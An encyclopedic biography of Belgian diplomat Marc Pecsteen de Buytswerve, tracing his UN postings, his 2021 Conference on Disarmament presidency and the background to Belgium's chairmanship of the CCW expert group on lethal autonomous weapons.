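# Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve: the Belgian diplomat who chaired the 2021 talks on autonomous weapons

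## From Buenos Aires to New York: diplomatic posts, 1991 to 2020

Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve (born 1961) is a Belgian career diplomat. He was Belgium's ambassador to the United Nations in New York from 2016 to 2020, then moved to the equivalent post in Geneva. Outside Belgium, he is known mostly for chairing the 2021 international talks on autonomous weapons, which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

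A permanent representative is an ambassador who heads a country's mission to an international organisation and speaks for its government. According to *Behind the scenes at the Security Council*, a December 2019 article from the Belgian Foreign Ministry, the New York mission drafted Belgium's positions for the Security Council, Brussels finalised them, and both kept checking with the minister's policy staff. So Pecsteen's statements from Belgium's seat were Belgian policy, but when he chaired a body or reported on its behalf, he spoke in that role instead. His own opinions are harder to find, though he gave a few in remarks for the same article.

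The Geneva post includes a seat in the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member forum set up in 1979 to negotiate disarmament treaties. The talks on autonomous weapons take place separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Since 2017, the states that have joined the treaty, known as High Contracting Parties, have discussed the subject in a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. The CCW term for these weapons is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

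The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others support. A chair who wants a result has to find wording that no state will object to.

### First postings and the cloning debate, 1991 to 2006

Pecsteen joined the diplomatic service in 1989, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Aanwijzingen nieuwe ambassadeurs* (2011), a notice of new ambassadors. The United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Belgium Presents Credentials* lists his master's degrees in law and in international relations from the Université catholique de Louvain. He was first posted abroad as an attaché, a junior rank, at the embassy in Buenos Aires in 1991-92. He then served as first secretary, a middle rank, in Islamabad until 1995 and in Vienna until 1999.

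Pecsteen de Buytswerve's CV from the Egmont Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Brussels, gives 1992 as the start of his posting in Islamabad, but UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Belgium Presents Credentials to the Director-General* gives 1991. Both official CVs have him in Buenos Aires until 1992, so the later date fits better.

At the embassies he did bilateral work, dealing mainly with the host country. In 1999 he joined the UN department of the foreign ministry in Brussels. By the Egmont Institute's dates, he spent 11 of the 29 years from 1991 to 2020 on UN work. Three of those were in that department and eight were in New York, in two four-year postings. He spent another two years on European affairs and 14 in postings to single countries, so he was a generalist who kept returning to the UN.

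Pecsteen first served in New York from 2002 to 2006 as a counsellor, a senior rank below ambassador. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2005) describes one piece of his work from those years in some detail. On 21 October 2004, the Assembly's legal committee, known as the Sixth Committee, was debating a treaty on human cloning, with two rival drafts before it. Costa Rica wanted to ban all human cloning, including "therapeutic" cloning, which creates embryos for medical research. Pecsteen introduced the other draft for Belgium and its co-sponsors. It would ban reproductive cloning, meaning the cloning of a human being, and let each state prohibit, suspend or regulate other forms of human cloning.

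Pecsteen argued that the two drafts need not conflict, since a state could still forbid every form of cloning at home under the Belgian text. A total ban would probably keep out the countries that were actually doing cloning research, and a treaty without them would achieve little. He wanted as many ratifications as possible rather than a "symbolic victory". The British ambassador supported his practical argument by saying that his government would neither negotiate nor sign a convention that banned both reproductive and research cloning. Costa Rica's delegate made the serious objection that the techniques were the same, so allowing research would give unscrupulous scientists an opening to attempt reproduction. The Belgian draft addressed this by requiring strict controls on research, but Pecsteen left the details to be settled in the convention.

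Unlike the CCW, which requires consensus, the committee could have voted, but Pecsteen advised against it. He argued that a deeply divisive vote was a poor foundation for international law and might drive some delegations out of the drafting. Because he was presenting a joint text, his argument is better evidence of Belgium's position and the sponsors' tactics than of his private convictions.

### Shanghai, Brussels and Kigali, 2006 to 2016

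From 2006 to 2009 he was consul general in Shanghai. A consulate general handles citizens, visas and business in one part of a country, while the embassy handles relations with the national government. He returned to Brussels in 2009 as deputy director in the office of the state secretary for European affairs, a junior minister. In Belgium, such an office is made up of the minister's own advisers and is separate from the permanent administration.

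Rwanda's government had agreed to Pecsteen's appointment as ambassador in Kigali by 1 August 2011, when the Belgian ministry published its notice. The two countries had suspended relations in 1994 and resumed them in 2004, according to Rwandan President Paul Kagame's website (2012). Two Belgian ministers visited during Pecsteen's posting. In August 2012 the foreign minister, Didier Reynders, called on Rwanda to play a positive role in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The following June the development minister, Jean-Pascal Labille, said that Belgium considered Rwanda a key partner in the region, as Paul Kagame's website (2013) reported.

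Pecsteen returned to Brussels in 2014 to work in the foreign minister's office. His United Nations CV lists him as director of the office, which would mean he ran it, while UN Geneva's lists him as "a Director" in it. He spent two years there before going to New York to speak on the minister's behalf.

### Permanent representative in New York, 2016 to 2020

He presented his credentials to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon on 22 August 2016, according to the United Nations list of new ambassadors. He took his first elected role in July 2017, when the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN body for economic and development questions, chose him by acclamation as one of its vice-presidents, according to its *Election of the Bureau of the Economic and Social Council for 2017–2018*. That October ECOSOC put him in charge of its 2018 meetings on "operational activities", the development work that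 UN agencies carry out in individual countries. In *Closing remarks*, Pecsteen de Buytswerve (2018) thanked the Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed, for making sure that member states actively discussed the Secretary-General's new proposals for that system.

The Egmont Institute's *Towards a world without nuclear tests* (2018) explains that Belgium and Iraq together held the 2017-2019 mandate to promote the entry into force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This arms-control assignment belonged to the Belgian state, which held a conference on the subject in Brussels in May 2018. Reynders was among the speakers.

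On 1 January 2019 Belgium began a two-year term on the Security Council, which has five permanent members with a veto and ten elected ones without. Pecsteen now led two deputies and a team of 22 diplomats, who met at 8.30 every morning to go over the day's statements. The Permanent Mission of Belgium to the UN lists at least 36 statements by him between mid-June and early December 2019, on Yemen, Colombia, Haiti, Darfur, Ukraine, Afghanistan and many other subjects. Only one of the 36 titles is plainly about arms control. Statements on countries such as Yemen or Libya may well have dealt with weapons too, but the titles suggest that arms control took up a small share of his time.

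#### The Iran nuclear agreement

The exception was Iran, which had agreed with six powers and the European Union in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and attached restrictions on missiles and arms transfers. The United States left the deal in 2018. One Council member serves as "Facilitator" for the resolution, and Pecsteen took over the role from his Dutch colleague in January 2019.

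The Facilitator organises the Council's discussions of the resolution, consults the governments concerned and reports every six months. He also supports the "procurement channel", through which states ask for approval to send nuclear-related goods to Iran. He cannot settle disputes, and the whole Council must approve his report. Pecsteen's first report went through a round of comments and then a no-objection procedure before he presented it on 26 June 2019, at the UN Security Council's *8564th meeting* (2019). He described himself there as an "honest broker" whose task was to identify the points of disagreement so that the parties could resolve them.

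The most persistent disagreement was over wording. The resolution called on Iran to avoid activity with ballistic missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons". Britain, France and Germany took this to cover any missile technically able to deliver one. They used the threshold in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement, which is the ability to carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Iran and Russia replied that the resolution did not mention that regime and that Iran had not designed its missiles for nuclear warheads. Pecsteen reported both readings and endorsed neither.

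He was less neutral about the agreement itself. He called it a cornerstone of multilateralism, regretted the deterioration around it, and urged all states not to undermine it. But he took that appeal from resolution 2231, which the Council had adopted unanimously, so it did not go beyond what the members had already accepted.

By his second briefing, on 19 December, Iran had exceeded the agreed limits on enrichment and stockpiles, and the United States had ended more of its sanctions waivers. At the UN Security Council's *8695th meeting* (2019), Pecsteen told members that they had received no proposals for approval through the procurement channel in six months. The EU's ambassador, Olof Skoog, had just told the same meeting that the channel "keeps receiving proposals". Both may have been right, if states filed requests that never reached the Council, but Pecsteen's statement gives a much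 better idea of how little trade was getting through.

He had also needed informal consultations to get agreement on the text of that second report, and he thanked members for their flexibility. He forwarded the report "as agreed among the representatives" in his covering note, *Letter dated 16 December 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019). Of all his work in New York, this comes closest to chairing talks under a consensus rule. It was easier in one respect, because a factual report can describe a disagreement without resolving it.

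#### Somalia, children in war and the presidency

Pecsteen also chaired the Council committee that oversees sanctions on Somalia, which then included an arms embargo. He travelled to Mogadishu and briefed the Council on the visit on 27 February 2020. *Letter dated 9 November 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium* (Kridelka, 2020) credits the trip with opening the prospect of renewed cooperation between Somalia's government and the UN panel of experts on the country. Philippe Kridelka succeeded Pecsteen in New York, so this is Belgium's assessment of its own work.

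Pecsteen's part in Belgium's chairmanship of the Council's Working Group on Children and Armed Conflict, in 2019 and 2020, is less clear. He counted two agreed texts, on protecting children in Syria and in Myanmar, as successes of the first year. He said Russia had opposed the Syrian text and China had been very reserved about the other, and that Belgian diplomats had persuaded both. He was speaking about the mission's record, and his remarks do not establish that he chaired the group's meetings. His deputy, Karen Van Vlierberge, delivered Belgium's statement at the Council's open debate on the subject in August 2019. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 23 December 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium* (2020), which contains Belgium's reflections on its two years in the chair, was written after Pecsteen had left.

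The presidency of the Council rotates every month in alphabetical order, and Belgium's turn came in February 2020. Pecsteen had said beforehand that "the role is limited". The president organises the work and watches for emergencies. At a press conference on 3 February, Pecsteen set out the month's programme and announced an event on cooperation between the UN and the European Union, according to UNRIC's *Belgium puts EU-UN cooperation on UN Security Council agenda* (2020). Kridelka counted 26 public meetings and 12 closed consultations that month. Belgium's foreign minister, Philippe Goffin, came to New York to chair two of the most prominent meetings, one on children in armed conflict and one on how societies deal with past atrocities.

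Two of the public briefings in February were about weapons. On 5 February members discussed small arms, including how investigators trace guns that end up in illegal markets. On 26 February they discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and issued a press statement supporting it. A press statement needs the agreement of all 15 members, so every nuclear power on the Council had to agree to the text. Kridelka does not name who presided at either briefing. Members also held closed consultations that month on Syria's chemical weapons and on the sanctions over North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes.

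#### His view of the veto

In his remarks for the ministry's article, Pecsteen opposed abolishing the veto. He thought some of the major powers might leave the Security Council without it, and that keeping them on it mattered more. The question is also relevant to the CCW, where consensus gives every party something close to a veto.

He also thought that a vetoed resolution could still do some good. Russia and China had vetoed one calling for a ceasefire around Idlib, in north-western Syria, but the elected members had still put pressure on them, because "No-one likes to feel isolated". Syria then announced its own ceasefire, which Pecsteen saw as an effect of that pressure. The timing alone does not prove this, and in February 2020, under Belgium's presidency, the Council was again meeting repeatedly about fighting in Idlib.

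## Permanent Representative in Geneva and at the Conference on Disarmament, from 2020

Pecsteen became Belgium's permanent representative in Geneva on 4 September 2020, the accreditation date listed in UN Geneva's *Permanent Mission of Belgium to the United Nations Office*. He presented his credentials to Tatiana Valovaya, the director-general of the UN office there. Four months later, Belgium took over the rotating presidency of the Conference on Disarmament. He spent most of that presidency trying to get the members to agree on a plan of work for the year, but they failed to do so, as they had for the previous two decades.

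### One ambassador for many organisations

Belgium's ambassador in Geneva has several jobs at once. According to Christophe Payot's *Permanent Representative*, the title of Pecsteen's successor covers the UN and other international institutions in Geneva, the Conference on Disarmament and the World Trade Organization. Staff at Belgium's Permanent Representation to the UN in Geneva also follow the international bodies for labour, telecommunications, post and intellectual property, as well as the physics laboratory CERN.

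The Netherlands divides this work between ambassadors. Robert in den Bosch, its disarmament ambassador since September 2022, says in Netherlands and You's *Meet the ambassador* that 12 countries have an ambassador in Geneva who works only on disarmament. His other counterparts at the Conference also represent their countries at the UN and elsewhere in the city. "Disarmament ambassador" therefore describes only part of Pecsteen's job. The Conference alone meets for 24 weeks a year, and in den Bosch finds it hard to fit in all the priority meetings even without covering trade or human rights. He adds that many countries look to the 12 specialists to organise meetings and chair committees. Pecsteen was not one of them, but in 2021 he presided over the Conference and chaired the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons.

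He had some help from the mission's staff. An undated UN Geneva list with Pecsteen as head of mission names Vincent Bodson as first secretary for "Disarmament and Administrative Affairs" and Dirk Naessens as counsellor for military affairs. Three diplomats on the list worked on human rights. Others may have held Bodson's and Naessens's posts in 2021, but if the work was divided the same way then, the mission's main disarmament diplomat also handled its administration.

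### How the Conference on Disarmament works

The presidency of the Conference rotates among its members in English alphabetical order, and each country holds it for four working weeks, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Adopts Annual Report and Concludes 2021 Session* (2021). Six countries therefore share the Conference's 24 working weeks each year. In 2021 they were Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, Cameroon, Canada and Chile, and Belgium's turn ran from 18 January to 12 February.

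Each president has only four weeks, which is very little time to settle a dispute among 65 states, so the six presidents of a session, known as the P6, have begun to work as a team. The 2020 presidents invited Belgium, the first president of 2021, to their regular informal meetings, according to the Conference on Disarmament's report for 2020. This let Belgium start preparing early. The 2021 presidents sent members a draft plan in December 2020, before the session opened.

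The Conference's agenda has seven items, including nuclear disarmament, an arms race in outer space and new weapons of mass destruction. Members adopted it on the first morning of the 2021 session. They disagree over the programme of work, which sets out what they will do about those items during the year, including whether to negotiate treaties or only hold discussions. Like the CCW, the Conference can adopt a text only by consensus.

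The Conference and its predecessors produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the nuclear test ban. By 2021 the Conference's stalemate was in its 25th year, according to *Developments and trends, 2021*, a review by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. One of the main disputes is about a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear warheads. The European Union wanted negotiations to start at once, while other members have insisted that the remaining agenda items get equal treatment.

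### A quarrel over observers

At the first meeting, on 19 January 2021, members disagreed over observers before they reached the programme of work. States outside the Conference must ask each year to attend as observers, and approval also requires consensus. According to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament opens its 2021 session under the Presidency of Belgium* (2021), members approved 29 requests, but Turkey objected to Cyprus's request, and Iran objected to those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Each time, Pecsteen announced that the request had failed for lack of consensus.

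More than a dozen states protested at each of Iran's objections. Iran asked whether its critics had been as concerned three years earlier, when members turned down a request from Palestine. Pecsteen regretted all three refusals, joined the calls to reconsider them and offered to arrange consultations, but had no power to do more. According to UN Geneva (2021), Iran also blocked a request from Yemen at a later meeting in January, arguing that the government making it represented only the Saudi-led coalition.

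In *Iran, Turkey block rivals from joining UN disarmament talks* (2021), Reuters called this a significant departure from normal UN protocol and warned that other bodies working by consensus might follow the precedent. The CCW, where Pecsteen chaired talks later that year, also works by consensus.

### The proposed programme of work

On the afternoon of 19 January, Pecsteen told members that there was "no need to reinvent the wheel", in the wording of UN Geneva's *Secretary-General of the Conference on Disarmament* (2021). The six presidents had updated a proposal that Algeria circulated during its presidency in 2020. Peru recalled that the Conference had come very close to adopting a programme that year, and Pecsteen said that many delegations thought the Algerian text had the best chance of winning consensus.

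He introduced the details in the last week of January. The package consisted of a programme of work, a decision on how to carry it out, and a presidential statement on improving the way the Conference functioned. It centred on setting up five "subsidiary bodies", smaller forums that would together cover the whole agenda. Members had created such bodies once before, in 2018. Each would meet four times between early March and the end of June. The Algerian text had provided for six meetings each, but Pecsteen wanted to leave time for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament concludes hearing general statements* (2021) records that he called this a good compromise.

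The first replies were mostly encouraging, though few states accepted the text as it stood. Switzerland strongly supported it and the United States had no problem with it. Egypt and Iran wanted amendments. India called subsidiary bodies the best that members could hope for in the circumstances, but asked to restore the original number of meetings. Pakistan thought the draft went beyond the agreement that had been emerging the year before, and Mexico worried that some of the changes would undermine the spirit of the Algerian proposal. Russia had already said it was inappropriate to change anything in the Conference's working methods, which suggested it would object to the third part of the package.

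#### Negotiating or discussing

On 4 February Pecsteen presented a revised version of the programme. According to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament hears statements on extension of New Start Treaty* (2021), he told members that they were not writing a treaty, or "not yet", and compared the programme to opening the door to the meeting room. He was asking states to treat the document as a procedural step that did not commit them to anything on substance.

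Several states disagreed. The Conference exists to negotiate treaties, and Iran and South Africa feared that a programme of discussions would weaken that purpose. Canada, one of the six presidents, had given the best answer in January, when it said that there was no subject on which every member was ready to start negotiating. A plan that required negotiations would therefore fail, while a series of meetings could at least clarify what each state wanted and how talks might begin.

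The presidents also tried to deal with the problem through the wording. Argentina welcomed an amendment under which the subsidiary bodies would consider legally binding instruments that could be negotiated. The United States said it read the same draft as a mandate for discussion only. A text both could accept was useful for getting consensus, but the disagreement would probably have returned once the bodies began meeting.

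Syria and Iran also objected to the package itself. They wanted members to consider the programme of work separately from the proposals on working methods. Syria argued that procedure was not what was holding the Conference back.

#### The final attempt

Pecsteen circulated another revision on the evening of Friday 5 February and brought it to a meeting the following week, the last of his presidency. UN Geneva's *Member States of the Conference on Disarmament do not Reach Consensus* (2021) gives a fairly full account of what happened.

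Many delegations disliked parts of the text but said they would accept it. Germany was "to a certain extent unhappy". Sweden wanted a clearer reference to a fissile material treaty. France would have liked a stronger mandate for "subsidiary body 2", while Pakistan warned that any change to it would set the Conference back. Cuba regretted that the bodies had no mandate to negotiate but was willing to support the text. Iran would join a consensus for 2021 only, provided it set no precedent.

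The United States then stopped making its support for the programme conditional on the appointment of a facilitator on working methods. Pecsteen said this meant there was no longer a package, which removed one of Syria's and Iran's complaints. He thought the Conference was very close to agreement and proposed that members act on the two remaining draft decisions straight away.

Russia, Syria, India, Cuba and Iran asked for more consultations. Pecsteen refused, saying that delegations had had the text since Friday, that nothing in it had changed, and that further attempts to improve it could make things worse. Cuba replied that the text had arrived at 6.30 p.m. on Friday and that the American concession had changed the situation. It also asked whether the other five presidents supported what he was doing. When Pecsteen asked again whether members would adopt the documents, India said it could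 not join a consensus, and Russia said it could not support them. Pecsteen declared that there was no consensus, said he deeply regretted it, and promised to keep consulting until his term ended that Friday.

Cuba had a point about the timing, because diplomats usually need instructions from their capitals and the American concession was only minutes old. India might have been open to persuasion, since it complained that there had been no open-ended discussion and that it did not understand the description of subsidiary body 2. A few more days would probably not have persuaded Russia, which did not regard the documents as a programme of work at all. Pecsteen's decision to force the question did at least make the two refusals public.

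The rest of the year also suggests that his handling of the meeting was not the main problem. Bulgaria took over the presidency on 15 March and spent its first two weeks consulting on the same issue, according to the Bulgarian Foreign Ministry's *2021 session of the Conference on Disarmament* (2021). According to UNODA, three successive presidents tried to bring back the subsidiary bodies. Members agreed only to hold thematic discussions, and they still had no programme of work when the session closed on 10 September. They could not even agree on a technical update to make the rules of procedure gender-inclusive.

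### The policy he represented

Sophie Wilmès, Belgium's foreign minister, set out the country's own position to the Conference on 22 February 2021, ten days after Pecsteen's presidency ended. It was more pointed than the texts he had put forward as president.

Wilmès called the Non-Proliferation Treaty an irreplaceable bulwark against the spread of nuclear weapons and urged India, Israel and Pakistan to join it without preconditions. This would have been awkward for Pecsteen to say as president, because India and Pakistan are members of the Conference and he had needed their agreement two weeks earlier. She also called for wider support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Belgium had campaigned for with Iraq a few years before. She backed work on ways to verify disarmament, because without checks no one would have confidence in it.

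The United States and Russia had just extended New START, the treaty that limits their long-range nuclear weapons, by five years. Wilmès welcomed this and wanted them to then negotiate cuts in all categories of nuclear weapons. According to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Opens High-Level Segment* (2021), she suggested that China stop producing fissile material for military purposes and be more open about its nuclear doctrine. She also regretted that some members had shut out observers. Pecsteen, as president, had said much the same about this.

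In a statement of aims before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, the Belgian Foreign Ministry committed itself to a world without nuclear weapons through "global, reciprocal and gradual efforts", while respecting Belgium's obligations as a member of NATO, a nuclear alliance. In other words, Belgium wants the nuclear powers to disarm together and in stages.

The Belgian Foreign Ministry takes a similarly pragmatic view of other weapons. Its more general policy statement, *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation*, describes weapons as indispensable for protecting security and peace, provided that states use them in accordance with international law. The ministry values disarmament for making people safer, not as "an end in itself". It also points out that states have banned some weapons altogether on humanitarian grounds, including anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers.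 The ban on blinding lasers is one of the CCW's protocols.

### Human rights and the end of his posting

Human rights took up a growing part of the mission's work in Pecsteen's later years. The UN General Assembly voted to give Belgium a third term on the Human Rights Council, which meets in Geneva, and the foreign minister, Hadja Lahbib, welcomed the vote in the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Belgium elected for a term on the UN Human Rights Council (2023-2025)*. The 36-month term began on 1 January 2023, and Pecsteen headed the mission for about the first 19 months of it. Lahbib came to Geneva to present Belgium's priorities when the Council's first session of the year opened on 27 February, as the ministry's *Hadja Lahbib presents Belgian priorities to the UN Human Rights Council* announced.

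Christophe Payot replaced Pecsteen in August 2024. He had run the Belgian ministry's trade policy department for the previous three years, and before that he was deputy head of the embassy in Washington. Like Pecsteen, he came to the disarmament post as a generalist.

What Pecsteen did next is unclear from public sources. UN Geneva did not mention a new posting for him when it announced Payot's arrival, and the CV in the Egmont Institute's *Marc Pecsteen* (2020) ends with his years in New York.

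## How Belgium came to chair the expert group on autonomous weapons

When Pecsteen's presidency of the Conference on Disarmament ended in February 2021, the CCW's expert group had no chair or meeting dates for the year. In April, the parties set the dates and gave the chair to Belgium, which had worked on the subject since the group's first session.

### Belgium's contributions, 2017 to 2020

For that first session, in November 2017, Belgium submitted the working paper *Towards a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A definition would determine which weapons a ban or a set of rules covered, but states could not agree on one that year. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, an analysis from the Danish Institute for International Studies, lists Belgium among the states that wanted to identify the weapons' central characteristics, along with the United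 States, Russia, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

Members of the Belgian parliament wanted more than a definition. In the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Résolution visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018), adopted on 19 July 2018, they made four requests to the government:

- to take part in the UN and CCW talks and work towards an internationally recognised definition of "killer robots"
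- to campaign with like-minded countries for a worldwide ban on the use of killer robots and fully automated armed drones
- to make sure that the Belgian armed forces never deploy killer robots in military operations
- to support civilian uses of robotics

They cited the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, in which Belgium had played a leading part. The resolution passed by 126 votes to none with 12 abstentions, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. Two of those who abstained, Hellings and De Vriendt, had earlier called for a broader ban covering research, production and trade as well as use, in *Proposition de résolution relative à l'interdiction de la recherche, la production* (2016). The 2018 text was only a request. The Chamber's defence committee later rejected a bill for an actual ban, according to The Brussels Times' *Commission rejects Groen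 proposal to ban 'killer robots'*.

Before the expert group met in March 2019, the Belgian foreign minister, Didier Reynders, called autonomous weapons a "humanitarian and ethical problem" but said that the first challenge was to agree on a definition. The Brussels Times' *Belgium is fighting the introduction of lethal autonomous weapons systems* reported that he hoped for an international approach with support from enough states, and a varied enough group of them, to have a real effect. Pecsteen had made much the same argument about the cloning treaty in 2004.

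Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg submitted a joint "Food for Thought Paper" to the March session. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, they described autonomous weapons as systems that can run through a targeting cycle without any human intervention, with the final intention of applying lethal force. On that description, a weapon that finds a target and then waits for a person to approve the attack would not count as autonomous. Delegations disagreed about whether lethality belonged in the definition. By September 2020 Ireland was arguing that it did not, according to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

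#### The principle on human-machine interaction

Belgium's strongest claim to influence concerns the eleven guiding principles. States adopted ten of them in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019). The principles are not binding, and many restate existing law. Under the principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. People remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should check whether a new weapon is lawful and consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring it. They should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology or treat it as if it had human attributes.

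The United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), the record of the parties' meeting that November, lists the added principle as item (c). Under this principle, interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. The interaction may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. States should judge how much interaction a weapon needs from the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

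*Belgium to chair group of experts on the normative framework of Killer Robots*, the Belgian Foreign Ministry's announcement of the chairmanship, says that Belgium proposed this principle and calls it the "keystone" of any future framework. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by ministry official Schelstraete, also credits Belgium with it. Both claims come from the same ministry, and the UN record does not credit any state with any of the principles. Still, the claim is specific and nothing in the record contradicts it.

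"Keystone" is a fair description of the subject. At the September 2020 session, at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", according to *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. Belgium was one of at least 16 that used the stronger term "meaningful human control". But the principle mentions only "interaction", a much weaker word. Britain and the United States preferred to talk about "human-machine teaming", according to Bruun, and they could accept a principle on interaction without conceding anything about control.

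#### The joint commentary of 2020

The 2020 commentary was more specific. Its signatories were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. Schelstraete counts ten states rather than nine and says they commented on four of the guiding principles.

Ireland's delegate presented some of the content in September. To judge whether a weapon complied with international law, states would ask whether people could supervise it and intervene, so that it could not redefine its own mission without human approval. They would also ask whether people could interrupt or switch off its autonomous functions. A designer or a commander could check these things, whereas principle (c) does not specify how much human involvement is required. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic report that the nine states linked human control to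 ethics as well as to law.

Seven of the nine countries submitted another joint paper in 2021, according to *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. The other two were Germany, which wrote with France instead, and Belgium, which by then held the chair.

### The chairs from 2017 to 2020

Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, who was running North Macedonia's mission in Geneva, took over for 2019. The parties named Jānis Kārkliņš, Latvia's ambassador, as chair for 2020.

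Kārkliņš was due to hold two five-day sessions, in June and August. The pandemic stopped both, so he asked states to explain in writing how they understood the guiding principles and put them into practice. The nine-state commentary was one of the replies. He then drew up a paper on the points the replies had in common, for example that humanitarian law applied and that states needed to do more work on the type and extent of human control.

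Kārkliņš did not stay to chair the discussion of his paper, and presented it at the September 2020 session as the former chair. Gjorgjinski, who had already run the group for a year, was back in the post by 27 August, the date of a "Letter from the new Chair" in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Bruun notes the change without explaining it. Kārkliņš may have reached the end of his posting, since ambassadors in Geneva often hand over such jobs when they leave. Pakistan's Farukh Amil had done so in 2019, before a CCW meeting that he was supposed to chair.

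### The disputed session of September 2020

By then states had been arguing for months about whether to meet at all. Most, including France and the United States, were willing to meet online or in a mixed format. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected that time differences and poor technology would put some delegations at a disadvantage. Russia wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person.

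The group met from 21 to 25 September, with some delegates in Geneva and others connected remotely. Delegates from 56 of the CCW's 125 parties took part. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela attended despite their objections, but Russia stayed away. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the first item as an "informal exchange on procedural matters". Delegations then spent the rest of the week on substantive issues.

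States disagreed most about the outcome. Austria, Chile and Costa Rica wanted to start negotiating a treaty, while France, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States thought it was too early. Gjorgjinski suggested dividing the work into legal, technological and military streams, but work in these streams did not begin that year.

In the following months Russia insisted that the session had "no official status" because of its mixed format. According to Bruun, the group had eventually agreed to that format. The group works by consensus, so this should mean that Russia did not object at the time, and its later position looks weak. But Russia's position could still cause trouble, because the parties could not treat the session as settled while one of them denied that it counted. Gjorgjinski did not issue his summary until 19 April 2021, seven months after the session, and he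 issued it as a working paper containing his personal observations.

The second session, planned for 2-6 November, did not take place. Neither did the annual meeting of the parties, planned for 11-13 November, which was to choose the chair for 2021. The UN attributes this to the pandemic. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic add that the quarrel over September contributed to the last-minute postponement.

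Both explanations are partly right. Davis shows in *Global and regional instruments for conventional arms control* that parties to the CCW's protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war also postponed their November conferences, so autonomous weapons cannot have been the only problem. But the pandemic prevented only a fully in-person meeting. A partly online one had been possible in September, and Russia's refusal to recognise it made it much harder to hold another. Bruun suggests that some states, Russia in particular, may have deliberately used the formalities to delay the talks.

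### The decisions of April 2021

The parties finally took the missing decisions in writing, using a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects before a deadline. They had used one in 2019 to replace Farukh Amil with Khalil Hashmi, but this time they had to settle a whole year's business.

They adopted "technical decisions", document CCW/2020/1, in April 2021. According to the United Nations' *Final report of the Preparatory Committee* (2021), these kept the Review Conference on 13-17 December, moved its preparatory meeting from August to 6-8 September, and put Yann Hwang of France in charge of both. The decisions also covered the expert group's dates and the remaining office holders, including Pecsteen. Parties to the protocol on mines had adopted similar decisions on 8 April, according to the Philippine Mission in Geneva's *Philippine concludes presidency of CCW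 Amended Protocol II process* (2021).

A single objection would have blocked the decisions, so Russia must have let them through. It put its complaint in a separate paper, CCW/2020/2, dated 13 April. This was a workable compromise, since Russia could keep its position on the September session and the group could start meeting again.

In 2019 the parties allowed for between ten and twenty days of talks in 2021. Reaching Critical Will's *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* lists the full twenty, in four periods between 28 June and 8 December. The last period ended five days before the Review Conference opened. Pecsteen sent his first letter as chair on 26 April, which left him less than eight months to finish work that the parties had planned to spread over two years.

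The Belgian ministry's announcement is undated. It begins "From today onwards", which suggests April 2021, when the parties filled the post, though the ministry could also have published it when the meetings began that summer. The ministry said that Belgium would deepen the substantive discussions and seek consensus recommendations on a "normative and operational framework", for the Review Conference to adopt.

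That phrase came from the group's 2019 mandate, and states read it differently. Some hoped it would lead to a treaty. Australia, India, Israel, Britain and the United States thought a treaty would be counterproductive and instead wanted a framework to guide the use of these weapons. The ministry did not mention the worldwide ban that the Belgian parliament had asked for, and a chair who needed all these states to agree could hardly have campaigned for a ban.

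### Possible reasons for choosing Belgium

At their 2019 meeting, the parties agreed to choose the 2021 chair with regard to "equitable geographical rotation", according to the United Nations record. They did not nominate a country or say which region should come next. Published accounts of the April 2021 decisions do not give a reason for choosing Belgium, so any explanation is an inference.

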